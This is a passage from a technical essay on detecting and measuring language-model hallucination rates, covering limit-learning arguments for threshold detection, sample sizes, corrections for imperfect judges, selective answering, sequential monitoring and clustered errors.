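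This version of the trick works for any threshold below 1/2. For higher thresholds, the opponent can alternate between adding only odd numbers and adding only even ones, which pushes the share of errors towards 1 and then towards 0. It can do this for every c below 1 and every K that contains infinitely many statements and leaves out infinitely many.

Developers can produce a pattern similar to that of a model that reacts to its detector. If a team makes its model more cautious after each bad verdict and more talkative after each good one, the share of errors may keep crossing the threshold.

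A detector that compares the share of errors measured so far with c still has a weaker guarantee. It answers "above" only finitely often if the upper density is below c, and infinitely often if the upper density is greater than c, although in the second case it may also keep returning to "below". Panigrahi and colleagues define their hallucination rate as a limit superior, so a test of whether a generator exceeds their rate β has the same one-sided guarantee. This guarantee is of little use in practice, because nobody can tell at any finite step whether the detector has already given its last "above".

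### Promises about the model

The detector can do better if the density is guaranteed to converge to some value other than the threshold c. It fixes a list of all statements. At each step it takes the longest initial stretch of the list in which every statement has a label, queries the model to find which of these statements are outputs, and calculates the share of those outputs that are false. As labels arrive, the stretch grows without limit and the share approaches the density. If the density is 12% and c is 10%, the share eventually stays above 10%, and from then on the detector correctly reports that the density exceeds c.

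The method doesn't use the list of candidates, so it works for any K. The opponent can delay the result by withholding an early label, but can't distort it. Counting the labels as they arrive would be a mistake, because the measured share would then depend on the order in which the opponent reveals them.

The density must not equal c. Suppose c is 20% and the model again produces every even number. If the opponent also adds a third of the odd numbers, 25% of the outputs are false. If it adds a quarter of them, 20% are false. The opponent aims for 25% until the detector answers "above", then for 20% until it answers "below", then for 22.5%, 20%, 21.25%, and so on. If the detector stops changing its answer, the opponent keeps its current target and the answer is wrong. Otherwise, the detector keeps changing its answer forever while the density converges to 20%.

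Detection is also possible, even if the density doesn't converge, when the detector knows in advance that either the upper density is at most a or the lower density is at least b, where a is less than b. The detector can compare the measured share with the midpoint of a and b. With a = 5% and b = 15%, the share eventually stays below 10% in the first case. In the second case it eventually stays above 10%, even if it swings between 15% and 60% forever.

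The second half of this promise has to be about the lower density. Suppose the detector knows only that the upper density is either 0 or 1/2. The opponent from the first example can keep to this condition and still win. It keeps adding odd numbers until the measured share is close to 1/2, and gets closer each time before it stops. If it switches infinitely often, the upper density is 1/2, but the share also falls towards 0 in between if the opponent waits long enough before adding odd numbers again. Kleinberg and Wei point out that a set's upper density can be arbitrarily close to one while its lower density is arbitrarily close to zero. If a model's errors form such a set, the measured share keeps crossing almost every threshold.

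No finite amount of data can confirm such a promise, because any finite beginning is compatible with any long-run density. The promise has to come from knowledge of the model. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, study generators that could supply it. They measure precision, the share of a generator's outputs that are valid, and distinguish upper and lower precision because the share may not converge. Some of their generators have a precision of one despite making infinitely many errors, for example by being wrong only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If a tester knows that a model either has a precision of one or has a fault that makes at least 10% of its outputs false in the long run, then a is 0 and b is 10%, and a cut-off of 5% will eventually separate the two cases.

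Exact detection would reject every generator that keeps making errors, even when those errors increase its breadth. Strauss and colleagues show that allowing errors at a vanishing rate can greatly increase breadth when the opponent permanently withholds part of K. In the extreme case, where the opponent reveals almost nothing, their algorithm's coverage of K approaches one, while the coverage guaranteed for generators that eventually stop making errors approaches zero.

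### What older theories of induction add

Philosophers met the same difficulty when studying long-run frequencies. Hans Reichenbach defended the straight rule, which takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency. If the frequency approaches a limit, the estimates approach it too. *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* (Kelly, 1991) describes modern learning theory as combining Reichenbach's standard of reliability with the methods of logic and the theory of computation. The detector that measures longer and longer stretches follows the straight rule and then applies a cut-off. The difficulty comes from the cut-off, because estimates can converge to exactly 20% while alternating between above and below it.

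The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem, proved in a later book by Kelly, that explains which yes-or-no questions a learner can settle in the limit. A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite amount of data contradicts it. A learner can always settle on the right hypothesis from a finite or countable list of competing ones if and only if each is equivalent to a finite or countable series of refutable hypotheses joined by "or".

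Exact detection with labels passes this test. "The model is clean" is refutable because a single counterexample contradicts it. "The model hallucinates" means that the first statement on the list is a hallucination, or the second is, and so on. One label and one query are enough to check each possibility.

Threshold detection passes if the density is promised to be either at most a or at least b, with a gap between them. Suppose a = 5% and b = 15%. Then the density is at most 5% exactly when the measured share never exceeds 10% after some output. For each choice of that output, the claim is refutable, because one later share above 10% contradicts it. "At least 15%" can be broken up into refutable claims in the same way. Without the promise, the alternating opponent shows that the two hypotheses cannot both be broken up like this.

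The encyclopedia's example is also a threshold problem. An ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observations can refute either hypothesis, since the swans seen so far could all be exceptions. But if she starts with either hypothesis and switches only when more than 70% of the swans she has seen are the other colour, she will eventually settle on the correct one. Her background knowledge implies that the long-run share of black swans is either 0 or 1, which is the widest possible gap.

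A threshold verdict is conditional on the promised gap, and whether to rely on that promise is a separate question. *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* quotes Kelly taking the same approach to a scientist's assumptions. He neither accepts nor rejects them, but chooses "to ask whether reliable induction is possible relative to them". If the promised gap does not exist, a detector may keep giving confident answers that never settle.

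### With true statements only

A wide gap isn't always enough when the detector has no labels. Suppose K is either N, the set of all positive whole numbers, or, for some n, the set containing the numbers from 1 to n and all the squares. The model produces every positive whole number. If K = N, its hallucination density is 0. For every other candidate, the density is 1, because the squares become so rare that almost every output is false.

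No detector can tell a hallucination density of 0 from a density of 1 here. The opponent can use the same trick as with N and the finite sets, except that it shows squares while it waits for the detector to answer "above". The detector then either settles on "below" for a model whose outputs are almost all false, or answers "above" infinitely often for a model with no hallucinations. The squares make every candidate infinite, so by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem an algorithm can still generate from this collection in the limit.

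The threshold does help with an earlier collection, which consists of N and every set formed by removing one number from N. No detector can solve the exact problem for this collection from true examples alone. But a model that produces infinitely many numbers can have at most one hallucination, so its hallucination density is 0 and "below" is always correct when c is above 0.

Finite output sets need slightly more care because a single false output can be a large share of the total, such as 25% when there are four outputs. The detector can guess that the missing number is the smallest one that hasn't yet appeared among the examples. At step t, it checks whether the model produces that number. If so, it estimates the share of errors as one divided by the number of outputs it has found among the first t numbers. This estimate shrinks to 0 for an infinite output set and eventually equals the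 true share of errors for a finite one. The same detector therefore works for every model, without any promise about the density.

Neither exact detection nor threshold detection is always easier. When the candidates are N and the sets that lack one number, only threshold detection is possible. When the even numbers are the only candidate, only exact detection is possible, unless the detector is given a promise about the density.

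With a promised gap, threshold detection is never harder than exact detection when the output set is infinite. If exact detection is possible from true examples, the first theorem provides an identifier. Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector can measure the share of the model's outputs outside K and compare it with the midpoint of the gap.

### A density version of the tell-tale condition

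A collection fails Angluin's condition if some candidate L has no tell-tale. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* describes such an L topologically as a limit point of the candidates strictly inside it, because every finite set of L's members is also contained in one of those candidates.

For a threshold, a smaller candidate should matter only if it lacks enough of L to change a density. This suggests the following conjecture.

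For a countable collection, threshold detection from true examples is possible for every infinite output set that meets a promised gap if and only if the collection satisfies the following condition. Each candidate L must have a finite subset T such that every candidate that contains T and lies inside L is missing only finitely many members of L.

We can call T a density tell-tale. N has one in the collection of N and the sets that lack one number, because every other candidate lacks only one member of N. N has none in the example with the squares, because any finite set of numbers is contained in some candidate that lacks infinitely many numbers. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so a promise of "0 or 1" would be no more useful than "at most 5% or at least 15%".

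The conjecture is unpublished and unreviewed, but each direction has a short argument. First suppose that every candidate has a density tell-tale and that the detector has access to them all. The detector guesses the first candidate on the list that contains every example so far and whose density tell-tale has appeared in full. As with ordinary tell-tales, the guess eventually settles, though perhaps on a candidate larger than K. This final guess contains K, and K contains the guess's density tell-tale, so the guess has only finitely many members that K lacks. These extra members can't change the density of errors in an infinite output set, so the detector can measure errors against its guess as if the guess were K.

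Now suppose that some candidate L has no density tell-tale. However many members of L the opponent has shown, some smaller candidate L′ contains them all but lacks infinitely many members of L. The opponent continues as if K were L′ and lets the model produce only members of L outside L′. If this went on forever, almost all of the model's outputs would be false, so the detector must eventually answer "above". Once it does, the opponent makes sure at least one new output is in G, shows another member of L, finds a new L′ that contains all the examples so far, and repeats. Either the detector stops answering "above" at some stage and is wrong, or K turns out to be L. In the second case every output is true, but the detector keeps answering "above".

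In this argument the opponent adapts the model to the data. If the tester already knows what the model can produce, a weaker condition is enough. The density tell-tale then has to exclude only the smaller candidates that would raise that model's error density from at most a to at least b.

For example, suppose K is either N or N without the squares greater than some n. N has no density tell-tale, so no threshold detector works in every case. A model that produces only squares is one of the hard cases, because its density is 0 if K is N and 1 otherwise. But if a model produces every number, its density is 0 whatever K is, and the detector can answer "below" without looking at any examples.

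### Wrong and missing labels

Wrong labels affect threshold detection much less than exact detection. In the original game, one wrong label can make the detector reject a clean model forever, but here it only adds one to a count that the detector divides by a growing number of outputs. After a billion outputs, a million wrong labels change the measured share by at most 0.1 percentage points, and their effect shrinks to zero as the number of outputs grows. A detector with a promised gap therefore needs no correction for any finite number of errors, and doesn't have to know how many there are.

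Infinitely many wrong labels can change the result. Let v be the upper density of outputs in G that carry a wrong label. In the long run, the measured share can differ from the true share by up to v in either direction. A model with a density of at most a may therefore appear to reach a + v, and one with a density of at least b may appear to fall to b − v. The detector can still separate them if b − a is greater than 2v. For example, if a is 5%, b is 20% and 5% of the outputs have wrong labels, the measured densities may reach 10% and 15%, and a cut-off of 12.5% still separates the two models.

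A gap of exactly 2v isn't always enough. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are certainly false and another 10% are disputed, meaning true in one candidate and false in the other. The density is then 10% or 20%, depending on which candidate is K. If 5% of the labels may be wrong, the opponent can label half of the disputed outputs true and half false, so that exactly 5% of the labels are wrong whichever candidate is K. The measured share is 15% and the labels are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the density is 10% or 20%.

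The errors have to be counted per output, not per step. In the earlier example, the opponent wrongly labelled odd numbers at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on. The share of steps with a wrong label tended to zero, but every odd number eventually got a wrong label. For a model that produces every number, v is 1/2, and the detector can't tell a density of 0 from a density of 1/2.

Missing labels increase the required gap half as much as wrong labels do. Suppose at most a share u of the model's outputs never receive a label. Some stretches may then never be fully labelled, so the detector uses the longest stretch in which at most slightly more than u of the outputs still lack a label. It counts only the outputs labelled false, which can underestimate the share of errors by up to about u but never overestimate it. The detector therefore needs a gap greater than u.

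If labels are flipped independently at random, the detector needs no gap, provided it knows the flip rate and the density converges to a value other than c. When each label is wrong with probability η, a density of d leads the experts to label a share η + d(1 − 2η) of the outputs false, so the detector moves its cut-off from c to η + c(1 − 2η). With a 5% flip rate, it should test a 10% threshold by checking whether the experts label more than 14% of the outputs false.

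### When the outputs are random

The case where the density equals c no longer causes a problem if the detector receives randomly drawn outputs with correct labels, instead of outputs in an order chosen by an opponent. The question is then about the hallucination rate p, which is the mean of a random variable that is 1 for a false output and 0 for a true one.

Statisticians have long studied which questions about a mean can be settled with only finitely many mistakes. *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable* (Cover, 1973) considers someone who tosses a coin repeatedly and has to say after each toss whether its probability of heads is a rational number. The paper shows that, with probability one, this person can be wrong only finitely many times. The problem seems hopeless because the observed frequency is always rational, and every interval around it contains infinitely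 many rational and irrational numbers.

Cover's test lists the rational numbers and finds the first one close enough to the observed frequency. If that number comes early enough in the list, the test accepts it as the coin's probability. Otherwise it outputs "irrational". As data accumulate, the test requires a closer match but searches further down the list. It revises its answer only at widely spaced times, because frequent revisions might lead to infinitely many mistakes.

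Cover illustrated the idea with numbers revealed digit by digit. After five digits of π/10, the first fraction in his list that matches is 71/226, at position 27,273. This is below the cut-off of 59,049 for five digits, so the test wrongly outputs "rational". After nine digits, the first match is at roughly position 13 billion, above the cut-off of about 390 million, so the test correctly outputs "irrational". His guarantee applies to every rational probability and to every irrational one outside an exceptional set of total length zero. He notes that nobody using the test can know when it has made its last mistake.

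A threshold is an easier question and needs no exceptional set. Cover uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which limits how far an observed frequency can stray from the true probability. If p equals c, then with probability one the measured share exceeds c only finitely often by more than an allowance slightly larger than

√(2c(1 − c) ln ln n / n),

where n is the number of labelled outputs. So the detector answers "above" only when the measured share exceeds c by more than this allowance. For c = 5%, the allowance is about 1.4 percentage points after 1,000 outputs and 0.05 after a million.

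If p is exactly 5%, the detector eventually stops answering "above". If p is 5.1%, the allowance eventually falls well below the 0.1-point excess, and the detector settles on "above". It therefore makes only finitely many mistakes for every value of p, without requiring a minimum gap between p and c. An opponent who controls the order can make the share approach c as slowly as they like, so no allowance is safe. This can't happen with random draws, because the typical size of their fluctuations is known in advance.

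The same approach can sort models into several grades. Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) extended Cover's construction from countable sets to some uncountable ones, and gave a procedure that determines which part of a countable subdivision contains the mean. *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing* (Dembo and Peres, 1994) gave a general topological criterion for when a test exists that almost surely makes only finitely many errors. Devroye and Lugosi (2002), who credit the definition to Dembo and Peres, call a class of distributions "discernible" if some rule almost surely eventually decides membership correctly, whatever the distribution.

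In the threshold problem, the rates up to c form a closed interval. The rates above c are a countable union of closed intervals, starting at c + 0.1, c + 0.01, c + 0.001 and so on. This matches the form in Kelly's theorem, because refutable hypotheses correspond to closed sets. Against an opponent, "the density is above c" can't be broken up this way, because no finite stretch of outputs can refute even the claim that the density is at least c + 0.1.

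Randomness helps only while p stays fixed. If the model changes after every verdict, or users start asking different questions, the labelled outputs no longer come from one distribution, and the share of errors can cross the threshold repeatedly.

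## How many labelled outputs does it take to check a threshold?

A detector that receives random outputs with correct labels can eventually determine whether a model's hallucination rate is above or below any given threshold, but it may need an enormous number of labels if the rate is very close to the threshold. A tester with a fixed number of labels therefore has to choose two rates, a < b, and look for a test that will probably pass any model with a rate of at most a and fail any model with a rate of at least b. Either verdict is acceptable for rates in between.

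The sample sizes below for telling 1% from 2% are worked examples, not published figures.

### Telling 1% from 2%

Suppose the tester draws n independent outputs from one model, labels them correctly, and fails the model if the share of false outputs is above a cut-off. If the hallucination rate is p, this share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 5% chance of error on each side, the cut-off has to be 1.645 standard deviations above a and 1.645 below b. Both are possible once n reaches about

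1.645² × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b)))² / (b − a)².

For a = 1% and b = 2%, this is about 1,550 labels. The tester expects about 16 false outputs at a rate of 1% and 31 at a rate of 2%, and fails the model if there are more than 22.

The number of labelled outputs needed grows quickly as the gap shrinks. The last column of the table gives this number when each label has a 5% chance of being wrong.

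| Rates to tell apart | Correct labels | 5% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 170 | 580 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,550 | 7,900 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 5,300 | 31,000 |
| 1% and 1.1% | 112,000 | 747,000 |

(The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough when few errors are expected. An exact calculation raises the 170 to about 180 and the 1,550 by about 1%.)

For a fixed a, a gap one tenth as wide requires up to 100 times as many labels. Reducing both error probabilities from 5% to 1% only doubles the number. Distinguishing a rate of zero from 1% took just 299 labels, because a single false output ruled out a rate of zero. If the tester tolerates a few errors, the decision depends instead on how many outputs are false.

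Computer scientists know this distinction from property testing, where an algorithm inspects a small random part of a large object. An ordinary property tester must accept an object that has some property and reject one that is far from having it. In 2006 Michal Parnas, Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced tolerant testers, which must also accept objects that are close to having the property. Here the property is "never hallucinates", and a model's distance from it is its hallucination rate. Distance from other properties can be very hard to estimate because it may depend on how the parts of the object fit together. A hallucination rate is comparatively easy to estimate because each output can be labelled separately, and the number of labels needed doesn't depend on how many statements the model can produce.

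### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

In practice the labels come from a judge that makes mistakes, such as a language model, a pattern-matching program or a hurried expert. Two numbers describe these mistakes. The judge's sensitivity s is the probability that it flags a hallucination, and its specificity t is the probability that it passes a true output. If the true rate is p, the judge flags a share

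r = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

of the outputs. Solving for p gives

p = (r + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In one example, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score overestimates the error rate when fewer than 25% of the answers are wrong and underestimates it when more are. A model with a hallucination rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 10.6%.

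With 5% of labels flipped, s and t are both 95%, and true rates of 1% and 2% become observed rates of 5.9% and 6.8%. The gap is slightly narrower, but most of the extra labels are needed because of false alarms. Among 1,550 outputs from a model with a 1% rate, the judge catches about 15 hallucinations and wrongly flags about 77 true outputs. Random variation in those 77 makes it hard to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate, so the test needs about 7,900 labels.

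*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) uses a different correction. It multiplies the number of hallucinated tokens a detector reports by the detector's precision (the share of its flags that are right) and divides by its recall (another name for sensitivity). The result is correct if precision was measured on text with the same hallucination rate as the outputs under test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. On a test set that is half hallucinations, its precision is about 95%. Using that precision for a model with a true hallucination rate of 1% gives an estimate of about 6%. Sensitivity and specificity are safer to reuse because they don't depend directly on how common hallucinations are.

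A detector's error rates can depend on the kind of hallucination. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, studied invented figures in financial summaries. Their automatic detector looked for amounts with a currency ("USD 1.3 billion"), bare amounts ("3.3 billion") and unsupported claims without a number ("revenue increased"). Measured against labels on which two human annotators agreed, it missed 1.1% of the invented currency amounts, 46.6% of the bare amounts and 45.7% of the claims without a number.

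These miss rates come from a validation sample of only 50. The paper describes it as 200 judgements for each kind of error, but the counts in its tables add up to 150. The 46.6% is 34 misses out of 73, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 58%, even if the judgements were independent. The comparison also leaves out every case on which the annotators disagreed (40 of the 150 for claims without a number), and the detector may do worse on those.

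The detector found invented bare amounts in 45.8% of the summaries by one fine-tuned model. With the sensitivity and specificity from the validation sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction raises this to about 85%. But 32 of the 34 misses were on source texts that contained no amounts. The detected rate for those texts was 0%, which the same correction turns into an impossible −8%. The detector's sensitivity differed between source texts with and without amounts, so each kind would have needed its own correction.

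### Using fewer human labels

The 7,900 labels are enough only if the tester already knows the judge's error rates. Otherwise, people have to label some outputs so that the tester can estimate those rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation that uses a small set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge, and a large set labelled by the judge alone. The test converts the threshold on the true rate into a threshold on the rate at which the judge flags outputs, then makes it stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

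They also derive the condition under which this beats using the human labels alone, which is very hard to meet when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a tester wants to show that a model with a true hallucination rate of 1% is below 2%, using a judge that misses 5% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of true outputs. Even with unlimited labels from the judge, the tester would need more than 6,000 human labels to estimate its false-alarm rate precisely enough, whereas 1,550 human labels are enough without the judge. In this test, a judge that catches 95% of hallucinations helps only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 0.7% of true outputs.

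The judge is much more useful when failures are common. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues use a threshold of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. If the true rate is 15%, a judge with a 5% rate for each kind of error roughly halves the number of human labels needed. They describe their control of false passes as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. They also acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures. At a rate of 1%, 100 human labels would include about one hallucination, far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

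Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same data. It starts from the hallucination rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it for luck. If the judge flags fewer outputs in that sample than in the large one, the sample probably contains unusually few hallucinations, so the estimate should go up. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

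human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample).

The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. With the 5%-error judge and unlimited judge labels, the 1%-against-2% test needs about 1,250 human labels instead of 1,550. If the judge's false alarms fall from 5% to 0.5%, the test needs about 470. In most of Feng and colleagues' experiments, methods of this kind were also better than their own test at recognising models below the threshold. Feng and colleagues prefer their test because it shows how good the judge is.

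Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-labelled sample comes from the same source as the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when this isn't true, for example if the people labelled an unusually easy set of questions. The Rogan–Gladen correction is still valid then, provided the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Lee and colleagues estimate that with the judge from their example, which passes 30% of the answers under test, about 200 human labels give a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That is precise enough to tell 20% from 40%, but not 1% from 2%.

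### Withholding doubtful answers

A developer can reduce a model's error rate by withholding doubtful answers. In selective answering, the model writes an answer, and a separate program withholds any answer whose confidence is too low. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) contrasts this method with training a model to abstain. The developer can change the cut-off without retraining the model, but still needs labelled answers to choose it.

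Conformal risk control, another method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, chooses the cut-off by counting false answers. Suppose people have labelled the model's answers to n questions, and k of the false answers would get past a given cut-off. The developer uses the most permissive cut-off that satisfies (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, provided all stricter ones satisfy it too. With 999 questions and α = 1%, at most nine false answers may get through. The probability that the next question receives a false answer is then at most 1%, averaged over the possible sets of labelled questions. The method needs no assumption about how good the confidence scores are, but the new question must come from the same source as the labelled ones.

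This guarantee counts all questions, including those the system declines to answer. A system that answers only 2% of questions and gets half of those wrong would satisfy it. Users probably care more about what share of the answers they receive are false, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. That share can go up or down as the cut-off becomes stricter, so conformal risk control doesn't apply to it directly.

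*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) controls this second quantity. For each possible cut-off, the method uses the labelled answers that would be accepted to calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate of accepted answers. It then picks the most permissive cut-off whose limit is at most α. The method uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, calculated from exact binomial probabilities. With no errors among 59 accepted answers, for example, the 95% limit is just under 5%.

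They tested seven models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with 100 random divisions of the data into calibration and test halves. The confidence score measured how much ten sampled answers to the same question differed in meaning. These are some of the results for a target of 5%:

| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Divisions with no acceptable cut-off |
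|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 4.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 3.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 5.7% | 99 |

Halving Qwen2.5-14B's error rate meant leaving 38% of the questions unanswered. With a target of 10%, it could answer practically all of them.

Vicuna-7B exceeded the target in the only division where the method found a cut-off. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna-13B averaged 5.5% errors over the 14 divisions where the method found one. These results are consistent with the theorem, which limits how often the method chooses a bad cut-off among all divisions, including those where it chooses none. If a method rarely finds an acceptable cut-off, the few it finds may come mostly from lucky calibration samples. A developer who gets a cut-off only after several attempts should distrust it.

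The theorem also requires a list of cut-offs fixed in advance and a stricter confidence level for each one, to allow for the number of comparisons. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou instead tried every score in the calibration data as a cut-off, without that adjustment, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or more. The program makes mistakes, and the method doesn't correct the reported error rates for them.

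### When the prompts or the model change

All these guarantees apply to one combination of model, settings and user questions. Suppose a model passes a test with a hallucination rate of 1%, and 30% of its users then move to a subject on which its rate is 5%. Its overall rate rises to 2.2%, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer who knows the rate for each subject can easily calculate the new overall rate. After an update to the model, the old labels may be useless for estimating the new rate.

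An update can also make the tester's estimates of the judge's error rates wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, small errors in the judge's assumed error rates become large errors in the result. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing one model's calibration for another led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. A tester therefore needs some human labels for each new model, even to check whether the old calibration still applies.

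Sequential tests use labels as they arrive, and Abraham Wald developed the standard one in the 1940s. To tell a 1% rate of false outputs from a 2% rate, the tester starts with a score of 1, doubles it after every false output and multiplies it by about 0.99 after every true one. These factors are the ratios of each result's probability at 2% to its probability at 1%. The model fails if the score reaches 20 and passes if it falls to 1/20, which keeps both error probabilities at about 5% or less. A model can fail after five false outputs in a row or pass after 296 true ones. On average the test takes roughly 900 labels if the rate is 1% and 800 if it is 2%, compared with 1,550 for the fixed test, though an unlucky run can take longer.

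The upper limit still works however often the prompts or the model change. As long as each new output has at most a 1% chance of being false, whatever came before, the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the rate was above 1% at some point. A pass may not hold after a change, because it covers only outputs that people have already labelled.

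A tester who wants to keep monitoring the model can't let the score fall indefinitely. After 5,000 labels at a rate of 1%, the score would typically be so low that returning to 1 would take about 4,000 labels at 2%. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method now called CUSUM. If the tester accepts one false alarm per 100,000 labels on average, a rise from 1% to 2% takes roughly 1,200 labels to detect. A rise to 10% takes roughly 55 labels if the tester sets the factors for that rate. But someone has to keep labelling a random sample of outputs for as long as the model is in use.

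### When errors come in clusters

The sample sizes above assume independent draws. Tokens in the same answer are not independent, because a model that has started to invent something usually continues for a while. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured this on RAGTruth, where people had marked the hallucinated tokens. A correct token was followed by a hallucinated one 0.4% of the time, but a hallucinated token was followed by another 90.7% of the time. Hallucinations therefore lasted about 11 tokens on average.

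With clusters of this length, consecutive tokens give about one twentieth as much information about the rate as independent ones, so telling a token-level rate of 1% from 2% would take about 31,000 consecutive tokens instead of 1,550 independent ones. One solution is to draw one answer per question and label each answer as a whole, but this measures the share of answers that contain a hallucination rather than the share of tokens that are hallucinated. In the RAGTruth test set, 943 of 2,700 answers (35%) contained a hallucination, while Itkin's figures imply that about 4.5% of tokens were hallucinated.

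Whole answers can be clustered too, for instance if ten of them rely on the same misleading document. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem. A language model judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and many pairs came from the same paper. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew whole papers at random from the 82 in their study, instead of individual pairs, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each new sample. A hallucination tester can resample whole documents or users in the same way.

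Clusters are also useful, because an alarm early in a hallucination can stop the rest of it. Itkin applies CUSUM to this problem, with tokens in place of labelled outputs. A program, rather than a person, scores each token as it appears, using features such as the probability the model gave it and whether the source supports it. The scores accumulate until they trigger an alarm.

A theorem by Gary Lorden limits how fast any such alarm can be. If false alarms are on average γ tokens apart and γ is large, the delay is at least about ln γ / D, where D is the average evidence per hallucinated token, measured as the logarithm of a probability ratio. Itkin estimates D at 3.5, which gives a minimum of 1.3 tokens for γ = 100. The real minimum is probably higher, because the calculation treats the features of neighbouring tokens as independent, and they are not. The corresponding D for telling a 2%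 rate from 1% with labelled outputs is 0.004, which is why that takes more than a thousand labels.

Itkin's best detector, a recurrent neural network with CUSUM, was much slower. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, it took 11.5 tokens on average to react, about the length of a whole hallucination, and caught only 24% of hallucinations. A linear detector that scored each token separately took 30.8 tokens and caught 31%. A non-linear one took 17.9 tokens and caught 40%, so most of the improvement in speed came from better scores for individual tokens, not from accumulating them. When Itkin counted each missed hallucination as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

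Even this false-alarm rate would be too high for most uses. The answers were about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens is roughly one for every answer without a hallucination. Itkin calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% of such answers would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. By Lorden's formula, the lower rate only doubles the minimum delay, to 2.6 tokens, but the detectors already missed most hallucinations when one false alarm per 100 tokens was allowed.
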